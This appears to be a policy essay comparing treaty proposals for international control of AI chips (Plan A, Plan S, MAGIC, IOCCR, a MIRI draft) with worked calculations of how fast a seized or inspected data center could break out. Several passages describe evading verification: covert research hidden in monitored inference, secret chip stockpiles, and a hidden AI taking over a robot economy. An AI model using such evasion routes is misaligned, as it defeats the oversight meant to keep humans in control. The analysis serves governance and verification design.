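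According to hardlyworking1, Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, thinks building more data centers is a good idea if scaling up quickly brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and mutual destruction is reliable. Scaling up quickly does bring large benefits if hidden projects are a serious worry. The case for building fails if any of the three conditions isn't met. The last condition has the least evidence behind it, because no government has tried a mutual destruction arrangement for chips.

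### Plan S, and the proposal to destroy the chips

The authors also describe a stricter alternative, Plan S, in which the world stops making frontier AI more capable. They think the best version would treat the stop as temporary and use it to plan a safe way forward. They write that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and see little safety benefit in training stronger models early on. But they fear that even a well-run Plan S would collapse into another race within a decade or so.

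Plan S does not destroy existing chips, and it lets chip factories and research into better chips continue. One reader of the announcement thought that letting them continue was a mistake that might make the whole plan harmful. The reader argued that if the halt ended after a few decades of cheaper and faster chips, the race would restart with far more computing power than it has now. This reader would instead cut the number of chips and factories and ban research into more efficient chips.

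Another reader asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A could not dismantle the industry by destroying a large part of the existing chips, factories, lithography machines and equipment for building those machines, and breaking up the engineering teams. The reader guessed that rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give diplomats time to revive a failed agreement. This is consistent with Scher and colleagues' estimate, but both are guesses.

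Kokotajlo answered that he wasn't sure, but that this might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried about hidden chips. In Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 of them gains little, because everyone else has far more. In a world without legal chips, the same project might be the only serious AI project anywhere. He imagined the secret project making methods ten or a hundred times more efficient during the 2030s while negotiators argued about how to restart.

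The reader replied that espionage would probably expose such a project, with a chance above 70%, and that countries which had just blown up their own factories would then bomb it. The reader also thought that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, so a project with no new supply would run short of working chips. The reader's last argument was that a secret AI would have less to work with in a world with few chips and robots, whereas under Plan A its builders might divert a few percent of the huge legal clusters and take over an existing robot economy.

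This exchange has the best argument on each side, and both depend on how long chips last and how well spying works. If chips last roughly five years, as the reader estimates, destruction gets safer with time because hidden chips wear out and nobody can replace them. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for chips that their owners store and run sparingly.

One contributor to the scenario prefers a middle course, Plan A*, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but do not try to stop researchers from finding better methods. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and the scenario treats it as one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A. Plan A* depends heavily on the chip shortage also slowing research. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the same chips would be about 59,000 times as useful after ten years.

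### The charge of a surveillance state

Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules, which several critics called an Orwellian dystopia, with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register and admit inspectors, and pharmacies record each sale in a database, but most people hardly notice. He expects chip factories to be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulation is.

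Ordinary computers would stay outside the system. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production were heading for about twice today's level, governments might have to cap and tax it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. He also notes that hardly anyone objected when the Trump administration adopted rules in January 2026 requiring chipmakers to verify their customers and have outside laboratories test chips.

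Alexander concedes that the plan has one real drawback, which is that it would ban companies from training new open-weight models (models anyone can download and run privately) after 2030. He also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt this ban and drop the parts of the plan that spread power.

His answer deals well with registration, but the stronger objection concerns what inspectors can read. A review titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan gathers nearly all AI use into monitored data centers and gives governments access to it as readable text, through taps on the optical cables. The plan promises consumers "zero data retention", meaning that companies do not store their conversations. According to the review, that full protection is capped at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and a weaker, probabilistic version at 100 million. The reviewer sees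 nothing that would force either government to keep the promise, whereas the chip rules are backed by an elaborate threat.

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except Plan S, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI. He added that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private inference. This large concession suggests that the privacy problems come more from particular choices in the plan than from keeping chips under inspection. Enforcement would remain a problem, since a government that controlled the sites could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else.

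### Reasons to sign and to comply

In the scenario, China signs because it is losing. In 2029 the United States has better models and far more chips, and Beijing thinks falling further behind is dangerous. The reviewer doubts that Beijing would see things this way. They put the American lead at about eight months and list many industries, from batteries to industrial robots, in which China is ahead. Kokotajlo accepted that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, as the side that is behind usually does.

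American support is also uncertain. The Plan A scenario predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies and gets around it by assuming a wise government. A writer for Semafor thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale". Kokotajlo told the outlet that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion.

Plan A gives the two countries almost no way to settle disputes after they sign. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning while they are in use. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators are alarmed. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the Americans accept one too. The reviewer objects that the plan has no intermediate step between a phone call like this and the destruction of both countries' chips.

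The threat of destruction could also backfire. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, Beijing might gain by triggering the destruction, and American officials would foresee this before signing. The reviewer adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows when missiles have been launched, whereas experts would disagree about whether a training run was dangerous.

Kokotajlo invited critics to propose something better and argued that even an unstructured deal would be better than the current situation. Today, though, neither Washington nor Beijing has a switch that can turn off the other's data centers. Governments would want to know the rules for using such a switch before they let anyone install it, so they probably wouldn't sign a deal without a workable dispute procedure.

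### What auditors cannot check

If both countries signed and every chip were where it should be, auditors could confirm the size of a training run and compare its code with what the company declared. They would still have to judge whether the research was dangerous. Another reader noted that, according to the paper's own footnote, a cheater could hide forbidden research in messages that pass through the monitored channels.

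Honest mistakes may be more common. The reader who wanted to dismantle the industry imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. In this scenario, academics suspect that the company's model has become smarter, but standard tests do not show it. The American regulator has 200 employees and is busy with complaints about bias and about a data center that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Months later, the models show signs of being more inclined to deceive, and the president is asked to pressure a dozen governments over a technical score.

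According to hardlyworking1, the failure that most worries Plan A's proponents is a harmful design that gets past every safeguard. They reply that today's safeguards are worse, which is true, but today's safeguards don't have to supervise 100 billion H100-equivalents. hardlyworking1 doubted that regulators could slow research by more than half this way, and was much more confident that they could control chips, factories and lithography machines, because those are physical objects.

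## Proposals for an international body that holds the chips

In the MIRI draft and the Plan A scenario, AI chips stay with their owners while foreign governments inspect them or hold a switch. Other writers would have an international body run data centers itself. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single guarded facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and commit states to negotiating an agency. A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would gather most of the world's frontier computing, for both training and inference, in a few monitored sites.

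Only the IOCCR would hold chips on a large scale. MAGIC would have the chips it needed for its research, and other owners would keep theirs as long as nobody used them to train a model above 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues say in a footnote that some versions of MAGIC could include a "compute bank", a central stock of chips that outsiders would use remotely. This is the closest their paper comes to proposing a place to keep surrendered chips. Miotti's treaty would not create an agency when it took effect. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate later about who should check the reports.

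| Design | Who votes | Who staffs the site | Who may use the chips | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not specified | Researchers recruited worldwide | Its own researchers, and perhaps outsiders through the compute bank | MAGIC itself |
| Compute-cap treaty | Member states, at a yearly conference | Present owners | Present owners, below the cap | Each state, on its own territory |
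| IOCCR | Member states, with higher thresholds for harsher measures | Leaders appointed by member states; other staff not specified | Member states, by quota | The organization, a large minority of members, or any state able to strike the site |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, by consensus | Present owners, alongside foreign inspectors | Present owners | The council or technical body, subject to veto; any member by force as a last resort |

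### Staff and users

MAGIC would choose its researchers for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to balance nationalities. They would work in separate compartments on systems cut off from the internet, and could not take a similar job elsewhere after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), which describes the same consortium, adds security clearances and regular tests for vulnerabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. The example is awkward because Soviet spies inside the project passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and because MAGIC would deliberately recruit citizens of rival states.

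Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that openness and security conflict. They would let every country join the ban on large training runs but admit few people to the most advanced research. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states. Most members would therefore receive finished results, such as medical discoveries. A country that handed its chips to MAGIC would give up using them in exchange for a share of future discoveries.

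Miotti's treaty would do more damage to existing services. Its second article would prohibit developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed that level by mid-2025. Read literally, the treaty would force companies to switch all of them off. The MIRI draft has the same ceiling but lets companies continue running models trained before the agreement, so the chips would keep far more of their value.

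Under the IOCCR, states would run the organization's models on its chips for approved purposes, while monitors recorded everything the models exchanged with the outside world. The organization itself could use advanced models only for limited tasks, such as safety research and defenses against cyberattacks. As trust grew, states would regain control of more of the chips used for inference.

A quota would divide computing time among the members, giving more weight to population and need than the present distribution does. The United States would be very unlikely to accept this. It has most of the world's AI computing capacity but only about 4% of its people, so any formula that gave much weight to population would transfer most American capacity to other countries.

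### What a veto prevents and what it blocks

The council in the MIRI draft makes every decision unanimously, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The council appoints and can recall the body's Director-General, who serves for four years. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change the limits on training or cluster size immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council could admit more countries, and each would also have a veto.

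A veto's effect depends on what happens when the members disagree. If American and Chinese inspectors disagree about a medium-sized training run, the run does not start. Neither country can raise the training ceiling on its own or turn the council against the other. Both would probably insist on these protections before signing.

If chips keep running until a decision stops them, a state with a veto can use it to protect itself after a violation. The draft does not exclude an accused state from the vote, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself and would never have to surrender chips as a penalty under Article XI. Each could also veto an order to power down one of its own data centers.

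The veto also makes it hard to tighten the rules. If training methods kept improving, lowering the ceiling on training to compensate would need both votes, and a state that was content to let the limit weaken could refuse.

Miotti's treaty would run into the same problem at the United Nations. States would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have vetoes. A yearly conference in Geneva would review the limits on training, but the articles that establish it contain no voting rule. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules for MAGIC either, and they leave aside whether governments would accept it. *Taking control* says MAGIC would bring "democratic oversight", with world leaders and AI experts determining when further development is safe, but a body with a monopoly on advanced AI would need a much more precise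 rule.

To keep the great powers from blocking a shutdown, the IOCCR proposal would let a minority of members, perhaps 30%, order a pause or operate remote off-switches. In an organization of forty members, twelve could switch off data centers in the United States over Washington's objection. The 30% figure is an example, and the proposal allows for a threshold above half. A high threshold could let a large bloc of allies protect its own project from a shutdown. If the threshold were low, a small bloc could shut down a rival's laboratories, along with any hospitals and banks that relied on the same chips. In Plan A, only the United States and China would hold halt switches.

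The IOCCR's executive would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community. Six countries agreed to form that community in 1951, eleven months after France proposed it, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952. Its executive had strong powers, but a council of ministers could constrain it and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. The community is a good precedent for setting up an international body quickly. It is a weaker precedent for having one hold chips, because its members were, or soon became, military allies under American protection, and its executive regulated mines and steelworks without taking possession of them. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such alliance when they discussed the 1946 plan for international ownership of nuclear material, and they disagreed about the veto, among other things.

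### Where to put a pooled facility

The simplest place for a pooled facility is the state that surrendered the chips, because nobody has to move them or build a new power supply. The IOCCR would begin this way, with existing training centers, and MIRI describes the clusters in its own plan as domestically controlled. But the host government can seize the chips by sending in police, without visible military preparations. The first warning would probably be that the cameras had gone dark or an inspector had stopped answering the phone. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, which helps with surprise visits but does little against a government that has closed the site.

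Holding the chips in a neutral third country would give more warning of an attempt to seize them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. To take the chips back, the state that gave them up would have to invade Singapore or coerce its government. An invasion would require ships and aircraft that satellites would probably detect days or weeks ahead, leaving time to disable the chips. A commando raid or quiet pressure on the host would leave much less time.

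The host could also seize the chips itself. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues treat this as an advantage and suggest moving important hardware to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. But a small state with that power would face constant pressure from both sides, and would have valuable chips to bargain with.

Small states also lack enough electricity to host most of the world's AI chips. Singapore's power stations produce six or seven gigawatts on average, while the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 probably need well over ten, including cooling. Singapore could host a research center or a modest pool of surrendered chips, but not most of the world's computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative to a single site, which would spread the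 electricity demand but add sites to guard.

Anyone who seized MAGIC would get the most advanced models in existence along with the chips. A pool that only ran older models would be less valuable to seize, although its chips could still train new ones.

The remaining possibility is to split the chips so that each rival hosts some that the other depends on, with chips in China serving American companies and chips in the United States serving Chinese ones. Plan A comes close to this by placing each country's new data centers where its rival's army could easily reach them. Either country could seize the chips on its soil with almost no warning, but it would expect to lose its own chips in the other country the same day.

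Placing chips in each other's territory works only if both sides have about as much to lose. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has received about seven times as much computing capacity as China since 2022. If each placed a tenth of its chips in the other's territory and both then seized what they hosted, China's share of the world's capacity would rise from 10% to about 16%, even after losing its own chips in America. If each hosted equal numbers, losing them would hurt China far more than the United States. American export controls exist to keep such chips out of China, so the United States would also have to reverse a central part of its policy.

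The IOCCR would put its sites in remote areas so that a state could destroy them with missiles if the wrong people took control of the organization. Scher and colleagues did not require this in their draft because data centers are often near cities already, and they think governments could shut the facilities down without much collateral damage.

A third country looks like the best site for a modest number of surrendered chips, because it would give the longest warning if the state most likely to want them back tried to retake them. Most of the world's stock would realistically have to stay roughly where it is.

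### Renting out computing

A country can benefit from chips held elsewhere, and RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) applies this idea to exports. It appeared after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from sales to China of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. RAND proposed that Chinese customers instead pay for remote access to chips in data centers run by American cloud companies. The companies would keep the hardware, verify customers' identities, and be able to cut off access at any time. Contract renewals would also allow more frequent negotiation than sales, since buyers replace chips only every three to four years.

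An international body could offer similar terms to a state that surrendered its chips, giving it computing time on them or a share of the rental income while the chips stayed in a third country. MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join its coalition with access to the coalition's computing clusters, and helping poorer countries financially. MAGIC's compute bank would also work by remote access.

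A body that rents out its chips keeps control of the hardware, but a customer who trains a model on them can download it and keep it after losing access. The body would therefore have to limit customers to inference or watch their training closely, and would face the same verification problems as inspectors under the MIRI draft.

The leverage that RAND likes could also lead customers to refuse. RAND's stated aim is a permanent American lead in AI chips, and Beijing would be reluctant to build its industry on computers that Washington could switch off. A neutral body might be a more acceptable host, but only if no single rival could order it to cut a customer off.

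### Where governments stood in October 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about handing over chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on September 25 (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, The Express Tribune, September 2026).

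The incident channel resembles the hotline between American and Chinese officials that Scher and colleagues thought governments could set up immediately. Their later steps are more demanding. The two countries would give each other confidential yearly reports on the locations and capacities of their data centers, and only then agree to limit training and consolidate chips. An international custodian would need those reports before it could start work.

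Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It commits companies rather than states, so it gives China no assurance about American chips. On the day of the signing, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, October 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*).

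The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, had already recommended in 2026 that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. IFP was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

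IFP also recommended building one fully verifiable data center, through a consortium of companies and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is probably the most useful preparation proposed so far, since any international custodian would need a site where the inspection methods have been shown to work. But IFP would tighten export controls at the same time, partly to increase American leverage, so Chinese negotiators would have to decide which policy reflected American intentions.

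### Would China or the United States comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favors AI agreements because it intends to break them. They say American companies would obey because American courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that a slowdown for everyone would help China catch up, since it is behind in the most advanced models and hardware. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control as precedents. They want the United States to act alone to deny China the technology.

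Dodge and Hochberg also call verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could count. (They note that an AI model wrote most of the section containing this argument.) This is a good argument about inference, which Scher and colleagues also find hard to monitor, but a much weaker one about chips. Dodge and Hochberg describe hardware as the most visible bottleneck in AI, and their own policy depends on controlling it. They show that export controls leak, citing for instance a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services, but those controls operate without inspectors in the buyers' data centers.

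The objection about unequal enforcement is stronger, especially against Miotti's treaty, under which each state would report its own hardware and stop its own training runs. It applies least to storing chips in a third country, because China would not have those chips to cheat with, though hidden chips would remain a danger.

China has reasons to doubt the United States as well. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also note that the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, although the treaty was meant to last indefinitely. A president who has promised not to hold AI back is unlikely to hand most of his country's computing power to an organization whose decisions he cannot veto.

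The IOCCR proposal would use European pressure to overcome American reluctance. France, Britain and their partners would form a coalition, strengthen the French and British nuclear forces and announce deliberately vague limits on AI development outside a shared framework. If a country crossed those limits, the coalition would respond first with trade restrictions, then with sabotage and, as a last resort, with missile strikes on data centers. The proposal leaves open whether this approach would do more good than harm. The organization would also need daily American and Chinese cooperation to run its sites, and governments that had joined under threat of attack would have a strong incentive to hide chips from it.

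## A worked example: 100,000 accelerators in one facility

A hypothetical site can show how much inspected chips are worth and how quickly a government could misuse them. Suppose a pooled facility holds 100,000 H100-equivalents from several owners. That is 0.5% of the 20 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, and close to OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000.

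An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because of the servers, network and cooling. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, or 150 with a small margin.

At the MIRI draft's 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost $3.1 billion. That price is still about right for H100s. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a price guide from a company that rents out chips, lists single H100s at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. But a large buyer today would choose newer chips. Nvidia's B200 costs about $37,000 and has 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, according to Epoch AI's sales data, so about 40,000 B200s would match the site's total rated speed for $1.5 billion.

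### What the chips earn

The simplest measure of the chips' value in use is the rent customers pay for them. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At $2.35 an hour, a chip earns about $20,600 a year and the site earns $2.06 billion.

Other published prices are higher. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, written for the cloud marketplace Akash, puts most rates for renting a single chip without a contract between $2 and $7 an hour and cites one market median of $3.39. According to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), Amazon's cloud business charges $5.97 an hour for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance. At that price the site would earn $5.2 billion a year, but a customer renting 100,000 chips for a year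 would expect a large discount.

In another public deal, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one, or at most $5 billion a year per 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate. The contract price of $2.35 is therefore a cautious basis for the estimate.

Electricity costs hardly affect the result. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running 150 megawatts all year costs about $105 million, or 5% of the rent. Even at twice that price, the site would keep about nine-tenths of its income after paying for electricity. The rent also covers staff, repairs and the building, so not all of the $2 billion comes from the chips themselves. On the other hand, customers rent chips because the work is worth more to them than the price.

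### Inference only, or switched off

If the site could run only inference, its income would depend on whether there was enough inference work for the chips previously used for training. For a low estimate, suppose the site had previously done the same mix of work as OpenAI in 2025, about half of it research and training, and the chips used for that half then sat idle. The site would earn about $1 billion a year after paying for electricity.

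The real figure would probably be closer to $2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If all five divided their chips as OpenAI did, a worldwide training ban would free less than a quarter of that capacity. Capacity has recently grown by a factor of about 2.6 a year, and at that pace buyers take up that much new hardware in under four months. But other companies also train models, and some current inference demand exists because developers keep releasing better models.

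If the chips were stored powered off, their owners would earn nothing from them but would save $105 million a year in electricity. The owners would still have hardware to sell or switch on later. It would be worth at most $3.1 billion today at H100 prices, and more likely no more than $1.5 billion, the price of the same computing power in B200s.

All these values fall over time. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and a customer won't pay much more for work on an old chip than for the same work on a new one. Each year's improvement therefore cuts an old chip's value by about 23%. The table applies that decline to rents and sale prices and shows income after electricity costs.

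| Year | All chips rented out | Inference only, half the chips idle | Sale value of stored chips at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.1–2.4 billion |
| 2 | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.9–1.8 billion |
| 3 | $1.1 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.7–1.4 billion |
| 4 | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.5–1.1 billion |
| 5 | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.4–0.8 billion |

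Over five years, the site would earn about $6 billion if fully used and $3 billion in the low case for inference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years. If the chips lasted only three years, a fully used site would earn about $4.5 billion.

The decline could be slower than the table assumes. The average price of a new H100 or H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) fell by only about 9% a year between 2023 and 2025, and rents rose in 2026 because chips were scarce. The investor Tunguz points out that the gap in hourly rent between the newer B200 and the H200 has grown from $0.28 in November 2025 to $1.80, and reads this as a sign that older chips are losing value. But a shortage can raise rents for older chips even if rents for newer chips rise more.

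An agreement that froze chip technology would change the figures much more. If rents stayed at $2.35 for five years, full use would bring in nearly $10 billion. Storage would also save the owners more, because the chips would keep most of their value and barely wear out while switched off. Without a freeze, storage makes sense for a pause of a year or two, but after five years it would save the owners less than $1 billion compared with destroying the chips.

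### The breakout formula

The time needed for a training run is a simple division:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the rated speed that a real run achieves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 50% utilization, the site performs about 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second, which gives:

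- 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling: about 10,100 seconds, or 2.8 hours
- 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs in 2025: about 5.1 million seconds, or 58 days

The second result depends heavily on the engineers. If they reached only 30% utilization, the larger run would take 97 days.

Turning the formula around gives the largest site that other countries could tolerate. Suppose they need 90 days to notice a seizure, agree on a response and carry it out. The site must then hold too few chips to finish the dangerous run in 90 days:

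number of chips = FLOP needed ÷ (90 days × speed of each chip × utilization)

The limit is about 65,000 chips for the larger run and about 130 for the MIRI ceiling. The 100,000-chip site exceeds both, though it exceeds the first only by a modest margin. The limit for the larger run would rise to about 195,000 if other countries could act within 30 days, and fall to about 32,000 if they needed 180 days.

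Better training methods lower these limits over time. The next table assumes the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after signing | Time for 100,000 chips to match a 5 × 10^26 run of today | Most chips allowed against that run, with 90 days to respond | Most chips allowed against the 10^24 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 days | 65,000 | 130 |
| 1 | 19 days | 22,000 | 43 |
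| 2 | 6.5 days | 7,200 | 14 |
| 3 | 2.2 days | 2,400 | 5 |

At the start, the host could pass the first test without giving up any chips by splitting them between two sites of 50,000 in different countries, each of which would need 117 days for the larger run. After three years of improvement in training methods, the same 100,000 chips would have to be spread over 42 sites. Splitting them up would therefore not work for long unless the agreement also slowed research into those methods.

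### Which run is dangerous?

The two limits differ by a factor of 500, so it matters which run is the dangerous one. Someone who seized the facility and trained a model from scratch with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and today's methods would get a model roughly as capable as those leading companies already had in 2025. If the agreement let those companies keep running their models, the seizer would have taken 58 days to catch up.

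To get ahead, the seizer would need a larger run. Epoch AI notes that the computing used in the largest language-model runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although data on closed models after early 2025 are limited. If the trend held, the largest runs of late 2026 used 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the site would take eight to ten months to match them. Matching a run ten times the size of the 2025 ones would take 19 months. On that view, 100,000 chips are fairly safe at first, and the 65,000 limit is too strict.

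Whoever seized the site might not start from scratch, however. Training a finished model further usually takes much less computing than the first run required, and if the site was serving a leading model, the model's files might still be there. The time to a dangerous result would then depend on how much extra training the model needed, and there are no good estimates of that. This is the best reason to take the lower limits seriously.

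The effect of a seizure also depends on how many chips the seizer already has. By Epoch AI's figures on where the chips have gone, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including its own production, and the United States had more than 14 million. Seizing the site would add about 5% to China's total and less than 1% to America's. Ignoring the slow connections between data centers, which would make a real run much longer, China could do the larger run on its own chips in about three days and the United States in about ten hours. A pooled site therefore adds little to what either country could do if it broke an agreement at home. A country with few chips of its own would gain much more, because it could use the site for runs it otherwise couldn't do.

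### What would slow a seizer

Soldiers can seize a building in an hour, but the formula assumes its chips start training immediately and run for weeks. How realistic that is depends largely on who seizes the site. Electricity is the easiest thing for other countries to interrupt, because the site's 150 megawatts must come through a few large transformers and power lines that they can bomb or disconnect. If the host government seizes the site, it controls the grid, so other countries would have to attack the site or its power supply.

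Moving the chips somewhere safer would take time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months from the delivery of hardware to the first income from it, although this was down to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia claims that large cloud companies got its newest systems into production in about a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A seizer might lack the prepared buildings and experienced staff that these companies had.

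This delay is the main advantage of storing chips outside their racks. Suppose reassembly takes 60 days and other countries take 90 days to respond. The site could then train for only the remaining 30 days, so the limit for the larger run rises from 65,000 to 195,000. If training methods improved threefold a year, the stored site would pass the test for about seven months. Better training methods don't shorten reassembly, so if other countries could always respond within 60 days, the stored chips would stay safe however efficient training became.

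An operator could get some of the same delay from a running site by leaving out the fast links that training needs. Epoch AI notes that networking equipment brings in only 15–20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, so removing it would give up much less hardware than destroying chips. But some of the links are inside the racks, and a rack with 72 B200s has the rated speed of about 180 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in 64 days. The site would have about 550 such racks. Slow cables between them would obstruct the larger run but would not keep the site below the MIRI ceiling.

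Whoever seized the facility would also need people who know how to train large models. A small armed group probably wouldn't have them, but the United States, China and several other countries do. Even a skilled team would need more computing than the formula allows unless it already had a good training recipe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs.

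If the operator encrypted the model files and another country held the keys, a seizer who cut the connection would have the chips but not the leading models. But the seizer could still download an open-weight model and start from that. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose training Scher and colleagues list at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The site could repeat a run of that size in 14 hours. Keys that disabled the chips themselves would be much better protection, once chips can support them.

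Seals, cameras and legal ownership would not slow down anyone who seized the facility. The calculation already accounts for the chips' age, and racks with fast links between chips need only new software to switch from inference to training.

### Breakout through inference

The calculation so far treats inference as harmless, but a model that can do AI research can also help someone prepare for a breakout. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure is uncertain. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few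 days.

Scher and colleagues worry that automated research could speed itself up and lead to AI well beyond human ability within months or a few years. They cite forecasters whose median dates for this kind of automation range from 2028 to 2033.

Someone who seized the site could first use the chips for inference, having models look for better training methods, and then start the 58-day run. If the models found methods that were three times as efficient, the run would take 19 days, so the research would save time only if it took less than 39 days. The whole field has needed about a year for a threefold gain. The models would therefore have to work more than nine times as fast as the field, on a site with about a ninth of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025. That seems unlikely with current models, so the seizer would probably do better to start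 training at once.

Research done before the seizure is a more serious problem. A government could ask the models on an inspected site to improve training methods for a year or two while the site stayed open and appeared to obey the rules. If they found a tenfold gain, the larger run would take six days instead of 58. Other countries would see no warning until the end, because the preparation would look like ordinary inference. Research could also speed up larger runs. A run ten times the size of the 2025 ones would take 19 months on the site, so even a year of research for a threefold gain would save time overall.

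Models cannot do all of this research by thinking, because they need training runs to test their ideas. In the MIRI draft, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission, and the site could complete a run of that size about every 100 seconds, or some 850 a day. Slow links between racks would do little to prevent such runs, since a single B200 rack could finish one in 15 hours. An inspected site limited to inference would therefore also need a ban on small training runs or a cap on their number.

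A ban on training would freeze models at roughly their level on the day it took effect, so an agreement signed a year from now would probably leave stronger models in service than one signed today. Today's models already lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, by the company's own count. The operator could allow only older models on the site, but customers would pay less for them, and income would fall below the estimates above.

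### How quickly factories could replace the chips

Destroying the 100,000 chips would rule out a breakout that uses them. The resulting delay would depend mostly on how soon someone could get new ones.

Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Amazon's chip volumes almost in half (*Changelog*), which brings the total to about 3.7 million. At that rate, manufacturers made 100,000 H100-equivalents every two and a half days.

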